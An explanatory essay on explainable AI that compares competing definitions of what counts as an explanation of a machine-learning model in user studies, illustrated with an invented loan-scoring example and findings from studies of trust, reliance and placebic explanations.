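# What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning model in studies with people: content, presentation and modality

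## Models, explanation methods and user studies

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. XAI researchers build explanation methods, which are algorithms that take a model, often with one of its predictions, and produce information about it. Some also run user studies, in which people receive this information and then answer questions or make decisions. Computer scientists, interface designers and psychologists all work on the problem, with different goals and measures of success (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, 2020). They also disagree about what an explanation is.

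A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using rules that a computer has worked out from data, rather than rules written by a programmer. The input might be a loan application, a photograph or a sentence. Any output is called a prediction, including a description such as "this photograph shows a mushroom". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions match the known answers in a set of past cases as closely as possible.

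Many models are black boxes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, calls a model a black box if either outsiders cannot access its parameters or it is too complex for a person to follow. Publishing the parameters removes only the first obstacle, because a large neural network has billions of them and hardly any are meaningful on their own.

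### An invented loan decision

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with a model. (The lender, the applicant and all the figures are invented.) Every score starts at 50, and approval needs 60. One applicant's income adds 8 points, her debts subtract 14 and her time in her present job adds 6:

50 + 8 − 14 + 6 = 50

She is ten points short of the 60 she needs, so the lender turns her down. If her debts had subtracted only 4 points, she would have got the loan.

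The applicant would see the same line whether that sum was the whole model or a summary of the model's behaviour in this one case. In the first case, the model would be a points table that anyone can check by hand. In the second, the lender might run a neural network and use an explanation method to reduce its behaviour to a starting value and three contributions.

An explanation of one prediction, like this one, is called local. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example by showing that debts affect the score more than income does across all applicants. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write a local explanation as *e(f(x))* and a global one as *e(f)*, where *f* is the model, *x* the input and *e* the explanation method. Which kind people need depends on their purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards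 A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that someone who wants a justification for a rejected loan needs a local explanation, while a scientist looking for general patterns or an auditor looking for bias may need a global one. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that most of the methods were local.

### Five kinds of explanation

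Feature contributions are the most common kind of explanation in those papers. A feature is one item of the input, such as income, and its contribution is how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Two popular methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and an average one among the features. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the predictions change and fits a simple model to the results. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) separates LIME into three independent algorithms, each with its own settings.

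A saliency map colours each region of an image by how much that region mattered to the prediction. One technique, occlusion sensitivity, covers patches of the image in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. Researchers also make saliency maps for the words of a text.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example, "Had your debts subtracted only 4 points, we would have approved you." This explanation leaves out other changes that would also have led to approval, such as an income worth 18 points.

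Example-based explanations show other cases, such as earlier applicants with similar files and the decisions they received. The user has to work out what the cases have in common.

Some models are readable by design, such as a points table, a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. They require no separate explanation method because the model is itself the explanation, which Nauta and colleagues write as *e* = *f*.

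### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call "correctness", is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They give the example of a second program that learns from explanations people wrote and then produces similar text about the model's decisions, which can be plausible but has no guarantee of being faithful. In the loan case, the lender's network might rely mostly on postcodes while the applicant reads a plausible explanation about income, debts and job tenure.

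A faithful explanation can also display nonsense, if the model learned it from flawed data. The user then cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation method. Saliency maps can mislead users too, because some closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture and does not depend on the model, as Nauta and colleagues report from earlier work. An observer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the model based its prediction on the bird.

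Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They give the same warning about studies that measure how well people perform with the help of an explanation. Their example is a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect anything the model did.

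Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. For example, they might erase the words an explanation marks as most important and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, because explanations simplify, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no. They would apply the same tests to models that are supposedly readable by design. Researchers had described attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that.

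### How researchers test explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to domain experts doing all or part of the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation lists. This third kind is easy to run, but its results are evidence about human understanding only if earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy is a good one.

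A minority of explainability papers include studies with people, but estimates of the share vary. Nauta and colleagues found such studies in one in five of their papers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found them in 128 of 18,254, or 0.7%. Their sample included every paper in a large database with certain explainability keywords in its title or abstract, whether or not it proposed a method. They examined only the 253 that also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and so missed studies that described their participants in other words, which makes 0.7% a minimum. For papers that introduce a method at a leading conference, one in five is the better estimate, at least up to 2020.

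A user study compares conditions, which are versions of the same situation that ideally differ in one respect. For example, one condition may show only the model's prediction, while another also shows an explanation. Each participant sees one condition in a between-subject design and all of them in a within-subject design. A within-subject design needs fewer people, which helps when participants must be specialists who are hard to recruit, such as radiologists. However, practice and fatigue from one condition can affect results in the next, so researchers vary the order to balance these effects. Of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, slightly more than 55% were between-subject, around 30% were within-subject and about 15% mixed the two.

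Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a mixed study of this sort. Their 102 participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. Eighteen people worked alone, 19 saw an AI's recommendation, and 65 saw a recommendation with an explanation. For half the session, the explanation was four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People working alone were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only a recommendation and 74% for those who also saw an explanation.

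In a Wizard-of-Oz study, named after the man behind the curtain in the film, researchers script the system's outputs or explanations. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used a simulated AI that was right three times in four. A hidden assistant triggered recorded answers in a robotic voice, with a short philosophical justification in one condition, and participants learned of the deception afterwards. The practice is fairly common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that seven used simulated AI. Scripting lets researchers decide when the system errs, but they cannot study whether the explanations are faithful, because there is no model for them to be faithful to. Researchers can get some of the same control with real models. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*,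 kept the models' outputs unchanged and picked ten visual puzzles for each condition so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

Buçinca and colleagues also gave 183 other people a proxy task, which stands in for the decision researchers care about. These participants had to predict what the AI would decide. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for their third level of evaluation, which involves no people. Rong and colleagues, like Buçinca and colleagues, use it for a task that participants perform.) The prediction task requires people to study the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can ignore it. Most participants in the proxy task preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but most of those making real decisions preferred the one that listed ingredients.

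Studies usually measure one or more of four outcomes: understanding, trust, reliance and task accuracy. Researchers measure understanding either by asking people to rate it ("I understand how the AI made this recommendation", on a scale from 1 to 5) or by testing it, for example by having people predict the model's output or say what change to the input would alter it. Across the studies that Rong and colleagues compared, explanations tended to raise the feeling of understanding, while results on tested understanding were mixed. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with questionnaires, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject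 correct advice. Task accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

An explanation can affect accuracy, trust and confidence differently. When the simulated AI made a mistake about a meal, participants who saw similar meals still answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for those who saw ingredients, but people trusted the ingredient lists more. Cohen and colleagues separated the effects in a study where 27 people solved visual puzzles, seeing first the AI's answer and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and barely changed with the explanation (48.8%). Confidence barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. The sample is small, and the result does not carry over to every task. In a separate study by the same team, on logic questions from a law-school entrance test, people who saw ChatGPT-5's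 reasons as well as its answers got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw only the answers. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that explanations increased reliance largely in the cases where the AI was wrong.

A loan officer who wants to rely on the invented model appropriately has to know when it tends to be wrong, which the sum of points doesn't show. Suppose the lender has compared the model's predictions with outcomes in cases kept out of training. The model was right for 90% of employees, who make up 80% of applicants, and for 65% of the self-employed, who make up 20%. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%. An officer who is told only the overall figure will rely on the model too much for self-employed applicants.

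Someone could tell the officer or the applicant the score and the threshold, the three contributions, what would have happened with smaller debts, the overall accuracy, and the accuracy for each group. This information could arrive as a table, a bar chart or a spoken sentence, and could come from the software, the lender's staff or, in a study, the researcher's instructions. Which of these facts, presented in what way and by whom, make up the explanation?

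## Competing definitions of an explanation

The narrowest definition in use includes only the three contributions in the loan example, because they are the only part that an explanation method produced. The broadest also includes the accuracy figures, the layout of the table and the remarks of the lender's staff. Several other definitions fall between these two, and researchers wrote them for different purposes, such as sorting papers, designing a dialogue or working out what it means to understand a model.

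### The output of a method

People who build explanation methods generally use "explanation" to mean whatever the method returns. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar on evaluation, uses the word this way. The output might be a list of feature importances, a decision rule or a chain of thought (intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer). The seminar's participants wanted to check that this output was mathematically sound before anyone showed it to users. The definition suits that purpose because a researcher can compute how faithful a set of numbers is without choosing colours or wording for it.

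This definition suits studies with people less well. The applicant sees a table or sentence that somebody made from the numbers, not the numbers themselves. Applied strictly, the definition would also mean that a Wizard-of-Oz study, where researchers write the explanations themselves, contains no explanations.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, define an explanation as something that shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. A clerk could give such an explanation without any software. Taken literally, the definition covers only single outputs and so excludes a general rule about all applicants, although the paper also discusses global methods.

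### A presentation of reasoning, functioning or behaviour

Nauta and colleagues needed a definition broad enough to cover the hundreds of methods in their review. For them, an explanation is a "presentation", in "human-understandable" terms, of a model's reasoning, its functioning or its behaviour, or of some part of these. A presentation of any one of these three qualifies.

Reasoning is how the model came to a particular decision, such as why an applicant's income and debts led to a score of 50. Functioning is the model's internal workings and data structures, such as what one layer of a lender's network computes from a postcode. Behaviour is how the model operates as a whole. An observer can establish this from outside, for example by submitting thousands of invented applications and recording how approvals change as debts rise.

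The word "presentation" makes form part of the explanation. If the lender shows the three contributions to one applicant as a bar chart and to another as a sentence, these are two explanations, although the developer of the method would see one. Only the terms have to be "human-understandable", so an explanation can meet this requirement and still confuse the person reading it. An explanation also does not have to be faithful to count as one, since Nauta and colleagues assess correctness separately, as one of twelve properties that explanations have to varying degrees.

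### An answer, and the exchange around it

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, hoping to replace researchers' intuitions about good explanations with evidence about how people explain things to each other. He separates three things that go by the same name:

- The cognitive process is the reasoning by which someone identifies the causes of an event and selects a few of them.
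- The product is what results from this process, and Miller defines it as an answer to a why-question.
- The social process is the transfer of knowledge from the explainer to another person, usually with the goal that this person knows enough to understand the causes.

Miller treats why-questions as contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program replies that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. When the user asks why the animal is not an octopus, the program replies that its function is only to classify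 arthropods. The last reply states a limit of the program, and the one before it describes the training data. Typical explanation methods produce neither kind of reply, but both answer what the user asked.

A participant who reads a fixed text on a screen receives a product in Miller's sense, but the social process hardly takes place because the participant cannot ask questions. Rohlfing and colleagues, who treat explanation as a social practice, put more weight on this process. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) adopts their distinction between the micro-level of an explanation, the interaction itself, and the macro-level, its context. In a study, the macro-level would presumably include the laboratory and why participants believe they are there.

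### Good answers and approximate models

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of an explanation should refer to its audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) sets out the two positions. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, whether or not the audience can understand it. On a pragmatic theory, it is a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. The paper favours a pragmatic theory for explainable AI, where the aim is for users to understand, but one that does not make explanation a matter of taste.

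Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects the best-known pragmatic theories of explanation, those of the philosophers Peter Achinstein and Bas van Fraassen, because he thinks they lack any objectivity. He keeps the traditional meaning of "explanation" and proposes understanding as a different goal.

Páez's main argument concerns truth. Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be factive, meaning that both the thing explained and the statements explaining it must be true. Páez argues that nobody can meet this condition for an opaque model, because even with the training data, the weights and the whole structure of a network, a person could not trace a particular decision back to its causes. For understanding, some philosophers require only the central propositions to be true, and Catherine Elgin argues that science depends on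 idealisations that are literally false, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods". A simple model can therefore help a person understand a complicated network without being entirely faithful to it.

Defining "explanation" separately from "understanding" also avoids two problems. If an explanation were whatever produces understanding, researchers could not know before a study whether they would be showing people an explanation, and the finding that explanations improve understanding would be true by definition.

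Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, object that most research on explainable AI builds approximations of a complex model and calls them explanations, when they are most like models in science. Newtonian physics, for example, works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert knows this and can use it safely, but a layperson who takes it for an account of how the world works will be misled.

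They use an example from Miller to show how an approximation that gives each feature a single weight fails. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will not change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, since it probably lost one. If it has two wings, it may well be a fly. The effect of a wing depends on how many are missing, which a single weight for "wings" cannot express. Similarly, the 14 points the loan applicant loses for her debts might be a good guide to what happens if she pays off a small part of them, but a bad one if she pays off everything.

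The objection is limited, because Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that an approximation can explain, though reliably only if its limitations are "clearly documented and understood by recipients". The recipient must know where the approximation is accurate, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Páez and Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that these models are partly false. Páez finds this acceptable if the person gains some understanding, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues require the person to know where the model stops being accurate. On their view, stating the limits helps make the approximation an explanation.

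### Any descriptive information about the model

Visser and colleagues surveyed studies of trust in AI systems. Their definition of an explanation starts from Nauta and colleagues' definition and adds the idea of cues from Schlicker and Langer. Users cannot directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues, which are the pieces of information they can observe.

Visser and colleagues hold that, in a study with people, an explanation consists of its content and how that content reaches the user. The content can be "any descriptive information about the model and its outputs", whether or not an explanation method generated it. They call the individual items descriptors, which include the prediction itself, the training data and the model's accuracy. Their examples of presentation include the interface, its modality, and a researcher describing how the system should work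 or what its limitations are.

The last example is untidy, because a limitation is a fact about the system and so should count as content, and elsewhere they list system limitations among the descriptors. The researcher is better thought of as the channel. Still, the breadth suits the literature they describe. They found that most of the papers did not clearly specify the underlying model, often because the researchers had only simulated one. A survey restricted to the output of real explanation methods would have left out much of this work.

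### Five hard cases

The definitions agree about an ordinary list of feature contributions that a user reads correctly. They come apart in less ordinary cases. Suppose that the lender gives someone one of the following:

- a bare confidence score, such as "72% certain";
- the model's overall accuracy, 85%;
- the full list of weights in the neural network;
- the sentence "We turned you down because the algorithm assessed your application."

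In the remaining case, a saliency map from a different system faithfully highlights the branch under a bird, but the user mistakes the highlighted patch for the bird's feet.

The verdicts below are inferences from the wording of each definition, not rulings that its authors made.

| Definition | Confidence score | Overall accuracy | Full list of weights | Misread saliency map | Sentence that looks like a reason |
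|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of an explanation method | No, if the model itself produced it | No, it comes from testing the model | No, unless the model is readable by design | Yes | No |
| Nauta and colleagues: presentation in understandable terms | Borderline: it describes an output but not how the model reached it | Borderline: it describes behaviour, compared with the truth | No, the terms are not understandable | Yes | No |
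| Miller: answer to a why-question, and the processes around it | No, it gives no cause | No, it gives no cause of this decision | No, nobody has selected the relevant causes | A product, but the social process failed | No, it has the form of an answer but gives no cause |
| Pragmatic view: a good answer for this audience, or one that produces understanding | Yes, if the person wanted to know how sure the system is | Yes, if the person wanted to know how often it is right | No, for almost any audience | No, not for this user | No, though the user may feel satisfied |
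| Mittelstadt and colleagues: approximations explain only if recipients know their limits | No | Not alone, but it helps to show the limits | No, it is the model itself and nobody can take it in | No, the user has been misled | No |
| Visser and colleagues: descriptive information and its presentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as worded | Yes | Borderline: presentation with hardly any content |

The definitions disagree most sharply over whether a confidence score counts as an explanation. Visser and colleagues list uncertainty estimates under "explanations of outputs". Miller concludes from his survey that "probabilities probably don't matter", and that people find a statistical relationship unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. But he is writing about answers to why-questions. A loan officer deciding whether to check a case by hand may have a different question, and "72%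 certain" could be a good answer to it.

With the saliency map, the issue is whether a failed explanation is still an explanation. Martens and colleagues evidently think it is. They list seven ways explanations can be bad. Their examples include reasons that cite "employment stability" when the model does not use it, and a SHAP output given to a layperson as the reason for refusing credit, both of which they call explanations. This definition seems more practical for research because it allows a study to find that an explanation failed.

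### Sentences that only look like reasons

Researchers have tested the last case on people, drawing on an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. In that experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of each of 120 people who were about to use a library's copier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

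In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) studied placebic explanations in an app that recommends meals. They call an explanation placebic if it has the grammar of a justification but no information. Their 30 participants, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw "real" ones.

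A placebic explanation read, "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account." The real version added that the algorithm would use these details to calculate figures such as minimum calorie intake, and then create the plan from those figures. Participants in the real group also saw how certain the system was of its recommendation.

Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real group. Eight people in the placebic group felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real group and two without explanations. Four people in the placebic group and four in the real group chose the salad, but nobody without an explanation did.

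Eiband and colleagues report these figures without significance tests because the groups were so small. The materials also had two problems. The app was a clickable mock-up with simulated recommendations, so the "real" explanations were not faithful to any model and were real only in that they had more content. The placebic explanations, meanwhile, had some content of their own. For the meals, participants read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is uninformative, but the sentence still promises a result, and three people in the placebic group who refused the salad mentioned that promise. Some of those who chose the salad may have been responding to this claim about the diet rather than to the word "since".

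Later studies have not settled what counts as an explanation. Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* used a working recommender on Wiski, a platform for mathematics exercises. Its 37 participants were students aged 13 to 18. Twelve saw a real explanation, 12 saw a placebo and 13 saw only the recommendation. Students given the placebo read that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Those given the real explanation read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a histogram of the attempts other students had needed.

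The placebo group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any measure. Real explanations did better than both on perceived competence, perceived transparency and a trust score that combined several scales, but not on a single question about trust. With about a dozen students per group, the study could easily have missed a small placebo effect. The real explanation also differed in length from the placebo and had a chart, which the placebo lacked, so the study cannot show that content alone made the difference.

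Two other experiments suggest that a poor explanation can be no better than none, or even worse. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, gave people an image classifier with explanations of single predictions. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations (plausible but not faithful) than when it gave none.

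None of these three studies repeats the one with the diet app, and the explanations are of different kinds. Users can disagree with a highlighted patch in the wrong part of a photograph or a doubtful claim about a song, but an empty sentence gives them nothing to disagree with. That may be why the nonsensical images did harm while the placebic sentences in the diet app did not, although no experiment here compares them directly.

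Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebic explanation as a baseline, because researchers who compare an explanation with no explanation cannot tell whether the explanation's content had an effect or whether any sentence in its place would have had the same effect. Ooge and colleagues also recommend this baseline.

### The argument for the broad definition

If even an empty sentence might change how people judge a system, there is a case for studying everything they see. Set out in steps, the argument for the definition of Visser and colleagues is roughly this:

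1. Users judge a system by everything they can observe about it.
2. Studies with people measure the judgements and actions that follow.
3. The object of such a study is therefore everything that the participants saw and heard about the system.
4. "Explanation", in research on people, should be the name for that object.

Visser and colleagues use the word "explanation" only for descriptive information and its presentation. Users are also influenced by things that describe nothing, such as their mood or their trust in the institution behind the system, and Visser and colleagues classify these as factors related to the user and the context. Users judge by what they notice, which may not include the explanation. One student in the experiment by Ooge and colleagues admitted, "I didn't really read the explanation".

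The second premise is hard to dispute, but the third does not quite follow from it, because an experiment measures differences between conditions. If two randomly assigned groups see the same screen and only one of them also sees the feature contributions, the experiment tests the contributions, not the whole screen. A defender of the broad definition can correctly reply that the result holds only for contributions shown in that way after those instructions, which is a good reason to report the instructions. Conditions also often differ in several respects at once, as in the mathematics study, and then the researchers have tested all of those differences together.

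The fourth step is a decision about how to use a word, and the main objection to it is that the broad definition erases the distinction between explaining and informing. An applicant who learns that the model is 85% accurate still doesn't know why the lender turned her down, and she could fairly complain that nobody had explained anything. The definition also causes trouble for researchers. Since the list of descriptors includes the prediction itself, participants in a "no explanation" condition have received an explanation, and the standard comparison between an AI with explanations and one without no longer makes sense as described. Martens and colleagues worry that explanations create an illusion of accountability, and a lender could easily create one if, under the broad definition, publishing an accuracy figure satisfied a demand for explanation.

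But the line between explanations and other information can still be drawn among the descriptors. Visser and colleagues list explanations of outputs separately from facts about the underlying model, such as its performance. A researcher can say that the control group saw the prediction alone and the other group saw the prediction with feature contributions, which is more exact than "without" and "with" an explanation. Information that gives no reasons may also be what the user needs most, as when the loan officer needs the accuracy for each group.

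This reply preserves the comparison but leaves the word "explanation" ambiguous. If the word covers both an accuracy figure and a list of reasons, "explanations increased trust" could be about either, and a reader has to look up which descriptors the researchers used. The broad definition therefore helps researchers decide what to record about a study, but their findings are clearer if they name the descriptor instead.

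### Reviews since 2025

Recent reviews have not converged on a definition. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with user studies and note that the field still lacks a unified, operational definition of explainability. One taxonomy they describe defines an explanation as the output of an explainable information system, which is close to the developers' usage. Other work they cite treats presentation format as a dimension of the concept. Martens and colleagues think that the search for a single good explanation is an ill-defined problem, because the answer depends on the recipient, the recipient's goal and the circumstances.

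At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI proposed that explanations convey a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid. Such an argument need not reflect how the model reached the conclusion. In his group's work, a language model generates the argument and then checks whether it accepts each fact and inference in it. Clark calls the result "faithful" on that basis, but this requirement is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because a model could accept every step of an argument that played no part in producing its answer.

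At the same seminar, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, in which he had found nearly 250 properties that researchers proposed for evaluating explainable systems. He suggested paying more attention to whether a study measures people's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. The loan applicant may understand that her debts lowered her score by 14 points without knowing whether paying off half of them would get her the loan, let alone how the network treats anyone else.

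## Content: what users can be told about a model

Whether paying off half her debts would get the applicant her loan depends on how the lender's model works. Suppose that it is a points table. On top of the starting 50 points, applicants gain one point for every $5,000 of yearly income and two for every year in their present job, and they lose one for every $1,000 of debt. A guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't, adds ten. The applicant earns $40,000, has been in her job for three years, owes $14,000 and has no guarantor:

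50 + 8 + 6 − 14 + 0 = 50

With half the debt, she would score 57, three points short of approval. To work this out, she needs another item of content besides the three contributions, because they do not include the rate at which debt lowers her score.

Visser and colleagues list the items, or descriptors, that studies of trust gave participants. The table applies their list to the loan, with invented figures. Most of the questions follow *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a guide for designers that pairs nine types of user question with information that could answer them.

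| Descriptor | Question it answers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What does the system know about me? | Income $40,000, debts $14,000, three years in the job, no guarantor |
| Prediction | What is the result? | A score of 50, so no loan |
| Uncertainty estimate | How sure is the model? | 72% certain |
| Local explanation: similar case | Why? | An earlier borrower with nearly the same figures did not repay |
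| Local explanation: counterfactual | Why not approval? What would have to change? | With a guarantor, the score would have been 60 |
| Local feature importance | Why? | Debts −14, income +8, time in the job +6 |
| Training data | What did the model learn from? | 30,000 past loans, 900 of them to self-employed people |
| Algorithm type and training procedure | What kind of system is this? | A points table fitted to past loans |
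| Readable model | How does it work? What if I paid off half my debts? | The full points table |
| Global feature importance | What matters most across all applicants? | Debts, then income |
| Performance | How often is it right? | 85% overall, 90% for employees, 65% for the self-employed |

### Where the questions come from

In 2009, the computer scientists Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions about context-aware applications, which adapt to their user's situation, and used them to draw up an early list of the types of information users can be given. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) summarises these types. Some cover the system's input, output and certainty, or how to control it. The others cover how it works, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what else it could do, and what it would do if circumstances changed.

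Liao, Gruen and Miller based their own list on the questions that existing explanation methods could answer. They found six types: how the model works, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different prediction, and how to keep the same one. The last type is for someone whose application has succeeded. A borrower with 66 points, for example, could take on another $6,000 of debt and still qualify. The list also includes questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance.

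They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM and collected 170 questions that users of their products might ask. The nine types covered 124 of them. Another 22 were about a particular product's subject matter, such as a request for an article's summary, and the list missed the other 24. The list therefore covered 84% of the 148 relevant questions. This is a generous test, since the designers were speaking on behalf of users and saw cards with the researchers' own questions during the interview.

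The 2021 guide came with a case in which users supplied the questions. A team was building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay, and nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions for it. One participant asked 12, beginning with why a patient was at risk and then what she could change in the patient's care. When asked what would make her comfortable using the system, she wanted to know who was in the training data and why the developers had chosen this algorithm.

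Liao and colleagues class her question about changing the patient's care as one about how to get a different prediction, and they suggest answering it with counterfactuals. But a counterfactual describes what would change the prediction, and she wanted to change what happened to the patient. A change to the patient's record could lower the predicted risk without making the patient any healthier. The distinction hardly matters to loan applicants, because the model's output decides whether they get the money.

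Researchers also disagree about which questions a counterfactual answers. The 2021 guide recommends describing the necessary changes both to someone who asks "Why not?" and to someone who asks how to get another result. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, assigns "Why not?" to contrastive explanations and "How could it be otherwise?" to counterfactuals. In the loan case, the contrastive answer might be that the applicant was ten points short and only her debts had lowered her score. The counterfactual might be that she should have found a guarantor.

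### What each descriptor adds

A list of a model's inputs can help even a loan officer who already has the applicant's file, because it also shows what the model leaves out. An officer who knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month has a reason to overrule a model that uses only the applicant's present income. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used this kind of information in an experiment where people predicted incomes with a model's help. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), reports that participants knew whether the model considered marital status.

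Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are reliable. A confidence score of 72% should mean that about 72 of every 100 predictions with that score are correct, but some neural networks tend to be overconfident. For a numerical prediction, such as next month's sales, the estimate can be a range. If a lender's model put an applicant's score between 44 and 56, the whole range would be below the lender's threshold. A range from 42 to 63 would include the threshold, which would make the refusal doubtful. Lai and colleagues found only one recent study that showed people this kind of uncertainty.

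Researchers disagree on how to classify uncertainty. Visser and colleagues count it as an explanation of the output, the 2021 guide lists it under performance, and Nauta and colleagues treat confidence as a property of presentation. Users may not find confidence percentages natural. One of the practitioners at IBM said that nobody goes around saying how confident they are, and called the percentage "a stupid and hard to use metric".

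Local and global importance are easy to confuse because both can appear as a ranked list of features. A researcher can measure global importance by shuffling one feature's values among the applicants and seeing how much worse the predictions become. Suppose that shuffling debts lowers the model's accuracy from 85% to 72%, while shuffling incomes lowers it to 79%. Debts then matter more overall, but an applicant with no debts could still be rejected because of a low income, and she would learn little about her own case from the global ranking.

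Information about the training data can help users anticipate errors. The practitioners at IBM reported questions about sample size, missing data, bias and the coverage of important subgroups. In the loan case, only 3% of past loans went to self-employed people, so a careful officer would be suspicious of the model's predictions for them even before seeing the 65% figure.

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy on data they have held back from training, so the figure may not hold if later cases are different. A model might be correct for 65% of self-employed applicants and 90% of the others. If self-employed people rose from 20% to half of all applicants, its overall accuracy would drop from 85% to 77.5% (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 65%) without any change to the model.

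Visser and colleagues found that studies of trust most often describe a system through local explanations and uncertainty estimates, and that few describe the training data, the algorithm or the system's limitations. Lai and colleagues suspect this is partly because participants usually decide one case at a time, so researchers tend to offer information about single decisions. By contrast, about two thirds of the products that Liao, Gruen and Miller looked at described the data or the algorithm, and just over a third explained individual decisions. These products all came from one company in 2020, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

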